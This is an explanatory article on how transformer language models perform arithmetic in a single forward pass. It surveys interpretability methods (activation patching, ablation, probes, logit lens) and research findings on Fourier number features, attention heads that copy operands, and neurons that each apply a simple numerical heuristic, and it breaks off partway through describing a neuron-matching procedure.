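# How language models add numbers: parallel heuristics and lookup features

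## The question, and how researchers look inside a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text without building in a routine for addition, yet many models given "36+59=" assign the highest probability to "95". Some models can also write out their working, with each line becoming input for the next. But a model can answer without writing any intermediate steps, in a single forward pass, which is one run from the input to the prediction of the next piece of text. The question is what happens inside the network during that run.

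The simplest explanation is that the model memorized small sums, which are common in training text, and stores "36+59=95" as it stores the capital of France. It would need 10,000 entries to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and a million to cover every pair up to 999, and it couldn't look up a pair that never appeared in training. The opposite explanation is that the model follows a stepwise algorithm that is correct for every input. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) posed roughly this choice in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, using the vertical addition that children learn as their example of a robust algorithm. A model could also do something in between, using rules that each cover thousands of sums (an odd number plus an odd number is even) without any of them being a method of adding.

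To add 36 and 59 by columns, a person first adds the units, 6 + 9 = 15, then writes 5 and carries 1. Next they add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and write 9 in front of the 5 to get 95. They can't finish the tens column until they know the carry from the units column. They have to remember the carry until they use it, and keep the digits 5 and 9 until the end.

If some part of a model held the carry, switching that part off should change its answer to 36+59 from 95 to 85, since the tens column without the carried 1 gives 3 + 5 = 8. If the model had memorised a table of sums instead, damage in the right spot should make it get 36+59 wrong but still get 37+59 right. Real networks don't fit either prediction cleanly.

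Addition suits this kind of investigation better than factual recall does, because a researcher can list all the inputs and knows the right answer to each. For example, a researcher can run all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and record how strongly a unit inside the model responds to each. Plotting the responses on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other, gives an operand plot. A unit that responds only to the first number shows up as stripes, and one that responds to the size of the sum shows up as a diagonal band. Researchers also know how changing an input should change the answer, since replacing 59 with 58 lowers the correct sum by one.

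### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. It first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it reads "36+59=" as four tokens: "36", "+", "59" and "=". Some other models split numbers into digits. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector at each position passes up through the layers.

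Every layer adds something to these vectors and hands on the total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $L$ as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a plain sum, a researcher can ask what any one term contributed to it.

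Only attention heads move information between positions. At the "=" position, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream. The model makes its prediction at "=", the last position, so both 36 and 59, or something computed from them, have to get there through attention.

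The MLP part of a layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, more than ten thousand per layer in Llama3-8B, and its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a single number that depends on the input, and $v_n$ is a vector that is fixed after training. The input therefore determines only how strongly, if at all, the neuron writes $v_n$ into the residual stream and, in some models, whether the sign is reversed.

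After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of "95" multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "95" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as constant for a given prompt. Many small contributions can therefore add up to a high probability for "95".

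Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the formula for the MLP, also called the feed-forward layer. They treat each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's key is its set of input weights, its value is the output vector $v_n$, and its activation measures how well the residual stream matches the key. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's key matches prompts in which both numbers are odd, and its value adds 0.5 to the logit of every even number per unit of activation. On "37+59=" its activation might be 2, which would raise the logits of "96", "94", "12" and every other even number by 1. On "36+59=" its activation would be zero, so it would contribute nothing.

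Geva and colleagues found evidence for this reading in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys, and graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern among the passages that activated each key most. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, the token that a value promoted most almost never matched the token that followed the key's top example. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but most neurons still had no match. The key-value picture is a good guide to what to look for, but each neuron still needs checking.

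Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. They then drew attribution graphs of how those units influence one another.

### Changing the activity: patching, ablation and faithfulness

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain attention head carries the second number to the "=" position. She can test this with activation patching. She runs the model on "36+52=" and saves the head's output. Then she runs it on "36+59=", overwrites the head's output with the saved one, and lets the rest of the run proceed. If the answer moves from 95 towards 88, the head carries something that distinguishes 59 from 52.

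To put a number on the effect, Nikankin and colleagues compare the probabilities of both answers before the patch ($P$) and after it ($P^*$), where $r$ is the original answer and $r'$ the answer to the other prompt:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

If the patch lifts "88" from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers "95" from 0.8 to 0.4, the two ratios are 3 and 2 and the effect is 1.5. Because the measure uses relative changes, a tiny starting probability can produce a very large score. Lifting "88" from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, though its probability is still only 1%. The measure is therefore better for ranking components than for estimating how much of the answer each one controls. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the ranking with logits in place of probabilities and got the same top components. This check matters because the experiments in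 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), on models of up to six billion parameters, gave different results depending on the metric and the method of corrupting the prompt.

The choice of the other prompt matters at least as much. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the technique traces only the difference between the two prompts. For example, if researchers patch activations from "36+49=" into "36+59=", a component that computes the final digit will look irrelevant because both answers end in 5. A component that tracks the carry will also look irrelevant because both units columns add up to 15.

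The direction of the patch also changes the question. Overwriting a component's activity in the run on "36+59=" tests whether the component is necessary for 95. Copying its activity from that run into a run on, say, "21+17=" tests whether it is sufficient to bring 95 back. If one head delivers the first number and another delivers the second, corrupting either makes 95 disappear, but restoring only one in the "21+17=" run does not bring 95 back, because the other number is still wrong. If two heads both deliver the 59, corrupting one would have no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head contributes nothing. Real models do have this kind of redundancy. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution.

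Ablation needs no second prompt. The researcher sets a component's output to zero or fixes it at its average over many prompts. Zero is a poor replacement because it has no special meaning inside a network and can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. An average disrupts the model less, but what it removes depends on the prompts used. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that averaging removes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. If a head's output is averaged over addition prompts only, the head no longer distinguishes 59 from 12, but any signal for "this is an addition" remains. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all four arithmetic operations in equal numbers, so their ablation also removes information about the operator. The expectation that a number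 should follow the equals sign is common to all their prompts, so the parts of the model behind it may not show up in the results.

Researchers use ablation to test a circuit, the subset of components that they think does the work. They ablate everything else and see how much of the model's performance remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues define as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

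$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(M)$ is its value for the full model, $NL(c)$ its value when only the circuit $c$ runs normally, and $NL(\emptyset)$ its value with every component ablated. Suppose the full model gets 36+59 right, so $NL(M) = 1$, and the ratio is 0.6 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives "95" a logit of 19 and "94" the highest logit, 20, then $NL(c) = 0.95$ and faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.875. By this measure the circuit reproduces 87.5% of the model's performance, even though it gets the sum wrong. Nikankin and colleagues call the ratio a proxy for accuracy, but it falls only slightly when the correct answer's logit is just below the highest.

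Faithfulness scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Miller and colleagues re-tested published circuits, including one that GPT-2 uses to fill in the right name in sentences about two people, and found that the scores changed a good deal with seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Some researchers also define the score differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as a distance between the output probabilities of the model and those of the circuit, so zero is the best possible score. Faithfulness helps to establish which parts of the model do the computation, but finding out how they do it takes other methods, even when the score is perfect. The whole model is trivially faithful to itself, and a small circuit that reproduces every answer could be doing column addition or looking up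 a table.

### Reading the activity: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and token position. Each probe was linear, meaning it used only weighted sums of the activity, and chose the answer from 1,000 possible numbers. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the prompts that the model completes correctly and tested them on the rest. If the probes fail up to some layer and succeed from there on, that layer is a good place to look for the components that write the answer.

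A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a probe reads the residual stream at "=" and predicts whether the units column carries (yes for 36+59, no for 36+52), and it is right on 99% of new sums. The model may still never compute a carry. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, which is enough to find a carry from two last digits, by adding 6 and 9, for example, and checking whether the total reaches 10. If the stream holds both last digits in a suitable form, the probe can compute the carry itself.

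There are partial remedies. One is to train the same probe on random labels, which shows how much of its success comes from its own flexibility. Another, which Barez and colleagues describe as amnesic probing, is to erase the direction the probe uses from the residual stream and check whether the output changes. If erasing the "carry" direction turned 95 into 85, that would be evidence that the model uses it. If nothing changed, the model might still use the carry information, because it might also store it elsewhere. A failed probe is weak evidence too, since the information may be there in a form that the classifier is too simple to detect.

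The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the matrix the model uses at the end to produce logits, so it requires no training. Applied to the residual stream at "=" after each layer, it shows how highly "95" would rank if the model stopped there. Applied to a neuron's output vector $v_n$, it shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises most when it fires. If these tokens are the numbers from 90 to 99, the neuron may play a role in computing 36+59.

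This method assumes that the middle layers store information in the same format as the last one. Geva and colleagues, who projected their value vectors in the same way, called the assumption naive and suspected that it fails in the lower layers. A vector that feeds later neurons may look like noise through the lens and still be essential to the sum. An extension called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can miss the intermediate steps that matter most to research on addition. Like a probe, the lens involves no intervention, so to show that a neuron whose vector favours the nineties helps the model reach 95, researchers must also check that it fires on sums in the nineties and that ablating it hurts those sums.

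## How numbers are represented and brought together

The token "36" enters a model as an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. Training adjusts this vector to improve text prediction, just as it does the vectors for "cat" and "because", so the vector need not represent a quantity. The layers that add 36 and 59 can only use information that is easy to extract from the vectors. Researchers have found that these vectors contain a number's rough size, its position in several repeating cycles, and its separate digits.

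### What a number looks like inside the model

If the vectors contain a direction along which larger numbers lie further out, so that 59 is further out than 36, a linear probe could estimate a number's size from its position along that direction. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, cite earlier work in which such probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true values but seldom matched them exactly. Position along a line is a poor code for exact arithmetic because neighbouring numbers are so close together. On a line from 0 to 999, an error of a thousandth of its length turns 95 into 94 or 96.

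Representing numbers as angles on a circle avoids this problem. If a clock hand makes one full turn every $T$ numbers, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. With a period of 10, the number 36 makes 3.6 turns, which leaves the hand at 216°. The hand points the same way for 6, 16 and 96, so the angle encodes only the last digit. With a period of 2, the hand points at 0° for even numbers and 180° for odd numbers. Researchers call these periodic components Fourier features, after the mathematics of breaking a signal into waves.

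| Period | Angle of 36 | Other numbers at the same angle | Angle between neighbours (36 and 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | every even number | 180° |
| 2.5 | 144° | numbers ending in 1 or 6 | 144° |
| 5 | 72° | numbers ending in 1 or 6 | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | numbers ending in 6 | 36° |
| 520 | 25° | none below 556 | 0.7° |

On the circle with period 10, noise would have to move 36 by more than 18° before it looked like 35 or 37, while on the circle with period 520, a shift of less than half a degree would be enough. But 36 and 86 fall on the same point on the short-period circles, so a model that uses them also needs some information about size. Whole numbers that differ by 5 are two full turns apart on the circle with period 2.5, so they fall on the same point. A period of 2.5 therefore sorts whole numbers into the same groups as a period of 5 but puts the groups in a different order,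 even though no two whole numbers differ by 2.5.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found these short periods in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520, the largest with a single token in that model, and treated each coordinate as a series over these numbers. When they broke the series into waves, the waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

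Zhou and colleagues also trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, worded like "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Then they applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP block. Some blocks raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, which they call approximation. Others raised the scores of all numbers in the same class as the answer, which they call classification. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers.

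Together, these two kinds of output can single out one number. For 36+59, a wave with period 10 that peaks at 95 gives 85 and 105 the same score as 95. Adding a broad wave breaks the tie in favour of 95 as long as its peak is within about 5 of it. If the broad wave peaks at 91, for example, 95 still beats 85, because 95 is four away from the peak and 85 is six away.

To test whether the model depends on both kinds of wave, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the blocks' outputs. One filter removed the waves with periods up to about 10, and the other removed the longer ones. Accuracy fell as follows, from 99.7% without a filter:

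| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

When the long waves were removed from its MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When the short waves were removed from its attention blocks, the answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly determines its last digit. The MLPs must also contribute to the last digit, because removing the short waves from both the MLPs and attention hurts performance far more than removing them from attention alone.

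The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the sums alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy but developed no waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with the pre-trained model's embeddings. They found the same periods in the outputs of Phi-2 and GPT-J, two open models they had only prompted with a few examples.

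Levy and Geva asked whether models hold a circle for every digit, not just the last one. Their probe maps a number's vector onto the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right)$$

where $t$ is one of the number's digits when written in base $b$. For the last digit in base 10 this is the circle with period 10 from the table. The circle for the tens digit repeats every 100 and moves in steps, so 36 and 39 share a point on it. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. In base 10 the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. Other bases typically gave 20% or less, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that tried to place the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral 7B reads numbers one digit at a time, so digits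 are unsurprising there, but Llama 3 8B reads 375 as a single token and has to learn that it contains a 7.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. On prompts such as "375+0=", they moved the number to the opposite side of one digit's circle in layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit (turning 375 into 325 if it is the tens digit). The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Editing the linear size component gave the intended number in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the output, but they had to magnify the edits 19-fold, and most still missed the intended number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store the number in other ways, or that some information may leave the number's position before layer 3.

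### How far models share these representations

Both of these studies looked at a few models that are now old. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from Meta's Llama 3, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and Microsoft's Phi 4 families. They ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength and found that the top 63 were the same in all eight. They picked 63 because it was the largest cut-off at which the agreement was perfect, so the result is less remarkable than it sounds. Still, the embeddings of other common tokens did not agree nearly as well at that cut-off.

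Their results inside the models are more useful. They trained a probe built from sine waves on numbers in natural text, such as quantities and dates, and it read the number with more than 90% accuracy in most of the layers they tested. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most of the others, apart from the first and last, so the format changes little as the vector passes up through the model. Probes trained only on made-up arithmetic prompts did much worse on natural text. This is a reason for caution about earlier studies, because nearly all of them used such prompts.

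Models that share a pattern may still store numbers along different directions or rely on the waves to different extents. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied answers rather than inputs in Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that reads both text and images. In layer 43 of 48, they searched for a small set of directions along which swapping the activity between two prompts also swaps the answers. They found 22, and repeated the search for sums and differences given as text and as pictures. Directions learned from text and reused on pictures of the same operation, or the other way round, recovered only 53.2% of the effect on average. After a single rotation and rescaling, the figure rose to 91.4%. The numbers are therefore arranged similarly in both cases, but along different directions.

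Juan and colleagues also tested how much of the effect comes from periodic components. The 11 most periodic directions recovered 84% of it in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it. Periodic components may therefore be common to all these models but account for much less of the effect in some of them. Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, and 13 of its 22 directions had little influence on the digit it was about to write. But swapping the activity along those 13 between answers that share a first digit, such as 52 and 57, changed the second digit to match in 77.6% of cases. So before the model writes the 5, it already holds information about the next digit.

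### How the operands reach the final position

A model could add 36 and 59 at the position of 59, where attention gives it access to the 36, and an attention head could then copy the result, 95, to the "=" position. Alternatively, heads could copy both numbers to the "=" position, where later layers would add them.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were the first to find evidence that models copy the numbers first and add them at the end. They applied activation patching to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, swapping the output of one attention or MLP block at a time between two questions with different numbers. They scored the effects with the measure of relative change that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. The largest effects came from the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers and, at the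 last position, from the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

A block can have a large effect because it carries the numbers or because it writes the answer. To separate these cases, Stolfo and colleagues also patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a block writes the answer, it writes 32 in both runs, so swapping its output should change little. If it carries the numbers, the swap should still disrupt the calculation, because part of the model now works with 14 and 18 and the rest with 25 and 7. The effect of the attention blocks hardly changed. The MLPs in the second half of the network went from 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) to 4.4%. Their share fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, another open model, and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B, where the researchers could only use single-digit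 answers.

The late MLPs matter much more for arithmetic than for producing numbers in general. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J questions that require it to repeat a number from the prompt ("Paul has" so many of one thing and so many of another), the late MLPs' share was only 8.7%. For questions about facts, it was 4.2%.

Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention block as one unit, and their patching showed where information flows but not how little of it the model needs. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) therefore removed as much of the information flow between positions as they could from Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many prompts that have the same token there and other numbers elsewhere. The vector for 59 then still encoded 59 as the second number in an addition, but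 nothing about the 36. In the next two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0), they let the last position read from all the others, while the earlier positions could read only themselves and the marker at the start of the text. After that, the last position had to complete the calculation without further information from the other positions.

The stripped-down model gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums of three numbers that the full model gets right. No position before the last could combine two numbers, so the model does not need to add the first two in advance and store the result. When Mamidanna and colleagues extended the averaging by one layer, performance collapsed. They also blocked the last position in the full model from attending to other tokens, one layer at a time. Blocking this attention in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task they tried, and blocking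 it in layer 16 hurt performance on all but two.

Very few heads copy the numbers. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads in total, and on sums of three numbers Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of them and keep 95.5% accuracy. Of the five that remained, one attended mostly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. The correct answer began to appear among the logit lens's top three predictions around layer 24, about eight layers after these heads copied the numbers.

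This route does not fully explain addition, even in Llama 3 8B. On sums of two numbers, the stripped-down model reproduced only 85.4% of the full model's correct answers, compared with 77.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the sums seem to depend on earlier exchanges between positions, or on copying in other layers. The wording matters even more. On "The sum of 36 and 59 is", the stripped-down model matched the full one completely, but it reproduced only 0.5% of the full model's correct answers on word problems about cookies and 0.1% on lines of Python code. The model presumably has to identify the task in such a prompt before it can collect the numbers, and the averaging removes that step. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, the copying took seven or eight layers, and the best stripped-down versions reproduced only 62.0% and 64.7% of the correct additions.

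### What a weaker model lacks

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, asked whether this division of labour distinguishes models that can add from models that can't. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open model from 2022, with GPT-2 XL. On prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =", GPT-NeoX-20B got 97% of the small additions right (numbers and answers up to 99) and 79% of the larger ones (up to 520). GPT-2 XL got 8% and 0% right, respectively. They applied the logit lens to the last position twice in every layer, after the attention block and after the MLP.

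In GPT-NeoX-20B, the readings after attention and after the MLPs were very different. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, between 87% and 99% of the probability fell on numbers. The first number being added was the top prediction after some attention block in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%, but neither ranked near the top after any MLP. The correct answer appeared much later, as early as layer 26 of 44 for small sums and around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones, with a final jump in the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, the two readings were nearly the same, and the numbers being added appeared in both.

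Baeumel and colleagues think that the division of labour is crucial to arithmetic ability. That may be right, but two models are limited evidence, especially since one has more than ten times as many parameters as the other. One of them, GPT-2 XL, reached 99.74% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it further, so its architecture is not an obstacle. Its embeddings already contained the periodic components before that training, so a useful code for numbers is not enough. It presumably lacked the mechanisms that collect the numbers and combine them.

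Because the lens usually showed only one of the two numbers, Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that the model treats one number as the input to a function and transforms the other into the result. This inference is weak, because the lens can miss information in the middle layers. In their own data, the lens did not reliably show the "+" until layer 37, but when they swapped the attention output in layer 14 with that from a subtraction, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than 30%. Information about the operator had evidently arrived by layer 14.

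The same weakness affects the evidence about when the answer forms. In the further-trained GPT-2 XL, Zhou and colleagues found that between layers 20 and 30 the lens rarely showed the exact answer but often showed a number within 10 of it. They inferred that the model refines an estimate step by step. Štefánik and colleagues dispute this, because their sine-wave probes could read the results of additions accurately at an earlier stage than that account predicts. The disagreement remains open because the models differ and a probe can pick up an answer that the later layers do not use.

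Studies also differ on what attention does. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that it carries the numbers to the last position, whereas Zhou and colleagues conclude that it works out the answer's last digit. Part of the explanation may be that the filter also distorts the numbers attention copies. If a head copies the 59 to the last position and the filter removes the short waves, the MLPs receive a number without a clear last digit, and the answer comes out slightly wrong even if the MLPs do all of the adding. This can't fully explain the difference, because the late attention blocks in GPT-2 XL favour numbers that share a class with the answer, and a copy of 59 would favour numbers ending in 9. But late heads can also read the last position, and may pass on what the MLPs there have already worked out. Mamidanna and colleagues found two heads in Llama 3 8B, in layers 26 and 28, whose output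 consistently pointed to the correct answer after it had already appeared in the MLPs.

### The step that remains

The attention heads bring 36 and 59 together at the last position. This is almost enough to give the size of the answer, because contributions to the residual stream along the same direction add automatically. The last digit is harder to compute. Suppose the heads write both numbers onto the same circle with period 10, where 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. Adding the two points as vectors gives a point at 270°, halfway between the places for 7 and 8, but the answer, 95, belongs at 180°.

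The model must therefore transform the two numbers in a way that adding vectors cannot, and evidence from patching indicates that the MLPs at the last position do most of this. We cannot tell from patching what the MLPs compute. They could look up the last digit in a table of pairs, combine many rough rules, as Nikankin and colleagues concluded from examining single neurons, or rotate one number by the angle of the other, as a rival helix-based account proposes.

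## Neurons that each apply a simple rule

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so one way to find out how the MLPs combine two numbers is to examine those neurons one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues did this in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a stored table of answers. In their account, a few thousand neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, and many of them directly raise the logits of answers that fit it. Each increase is small, but the correct answer receives more of them than any other number.

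They used bare prompts such as "226-68=", with no worked examples and no extra training, and covered the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300. For division they counted only the whole part of the quotient, so 45÷4 is 11. They left out prompts with a negative answer or an answer longer than one token. The models differ greatly in how many of these prompts they get right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
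|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models look good at division mainly because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, and the main experiments gave similar results in the other three models.

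### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the circuit with activation patching. They took 100 correctly answered prompts for each operation and paired each with a random prompt that has a different answer, such as "21+17=" for "226-68=". Then they patched one attention head or MLP at a time. The first MLP had a large effect at the positions of the numbers and the operator, and the middle and late MLPs had a large effect at the last position. Few attention heads had a large effect.

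Three of those heads serve all four operations in Llama3-8B. One in layer 16 copies the first number to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. These heads could deliver a partial result, because the position of 68 can receive information about 226. To test this, the researchers blocked information from earlier tokens from reaching the positions that the heads read. Performance did not change, so the last position receives 226 and 68 as separate numbers. This agrees with what Mamidanna and colleagues later found in layers 15 and 16.

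Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. With these heads and all the MLPs running normally, and everything else fixed at its average, faithfulness was 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.96 for division and 0.90 for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues give the overall average as 0.96. This high score is less impressive because the circuit includes every MLP in the model and so is not a small part of it.

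Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onward of Llama3-8B's 32 layers. The corresponding layer was 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B, 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and 17 of 28 in GPT-J. No attention head in Llama3-8B's addition and subtraction circuits lies beyond layer 16, which leaves the later MLPs to write the answer. This inference is weaker for multiplication, where five of the 20 heads lie in layers 17 to 22.

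The researchers next patched every neuron in these later MLPs separately. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the neurons there, and fixed the others at their averages. Over 16 layers, this makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. On average, two operations share about 2,240 of their 3,200 neurons, or 54% of the two sets combined. Because the overlap is only partial, Nikankin and colleagues treated the four operations as separate circuits at the level of neurons.

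The first MLP also needs only about 1% of its neurons. No information has moved between the positions of the numbers and the operator yet, so each neuron responds to a single token. One fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. When the attention heads copy 68 to the last position, they can therefore copy some of its numerical properties too.

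### What the neurons respond to

For each of the top neurons, Nikankin and colleagues drew an operand plot and used the logit lens to see which numbers its output vector promotes. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. They call this a direct heuristic because the neuron responds to both operands together and promotes the matching answers.

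Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. One neuron that fires on "226-68=" responds whenever the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 after division by 50, and 68 leaves 18. A neuron like this can't favour the right answers, because they also depend on the first number. Nikankin and colleagues call it an indirect heuristic and suggest that its output is mostly useful to later layers. For example, neuron 1463 in layer 17 responds when the numbers being added leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Nine of the ten numbers it favours most end in 2, but two such inputs always have a sum ending in 4 or 9. The neuron seems to record a property of the inputs and contribute little to the answer directly.

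After looking through many plots, the researchers defined five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | the result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
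| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | in subtraction, the neuron favours "0" |
| Several results (division only) | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | the answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some neurons match a rule very closely. In multiplication, neuron 9988 in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and its top ten numbers (585, 936, 546 and so on) are all multiples of 13. Other neurons fit several descriptions. In addition, the top ten numbers for neuron 9208 in layer 31 are exactly 250 to 259, and the researchers' method gives it three labels: results from 240 to 270, from 250 to 300, and with 5 in the tens place.

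### How several rules single out 158

Two of the rules in the researchers' own illustration of 226−68 concern the result directly. One group of neurons favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers that end in 8. Together they leave three candidates: 158, 168 and 178. To see how further rules settle the matter, add two invented ones of the same types, one for results from 130 to 160 and one for results that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 3. Suppose each rule adds 0.5 to the logit of every number that fits it:

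| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 155 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 148 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 168 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The lead of 158 over 155 is only 0.5, so 158 is about 1.6 times as probable. If ten neurons applied each rule, the lead would be 5 and 158 would be about 150 times as probable. No single neuron has to identify 158, and each rule also helps with thousands of other subtractions. A model could answer problems it has never seen this way, without having a general method.

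The combination resembles the mix of approximation and classification that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic components in that study as only part of the explanation, because they found many other types of rule.

A rule such as "the result ends in 8" describes when a neuron fires, but not how the neuron detects that 226−68 ends in 8. Finding out how these neurons combine the two last digits requires a closer look at their inputs.

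### Matching a neuron to a rule

The researchers could not sort thousands of neurons by eye, so they wrote a procedure that compares a neuron with a rule. It works as follows for neuron 12439 and the rule "the result is between 150 and 180":

1. Record the neuron's activation at the last position for every subtraction in the range studied.
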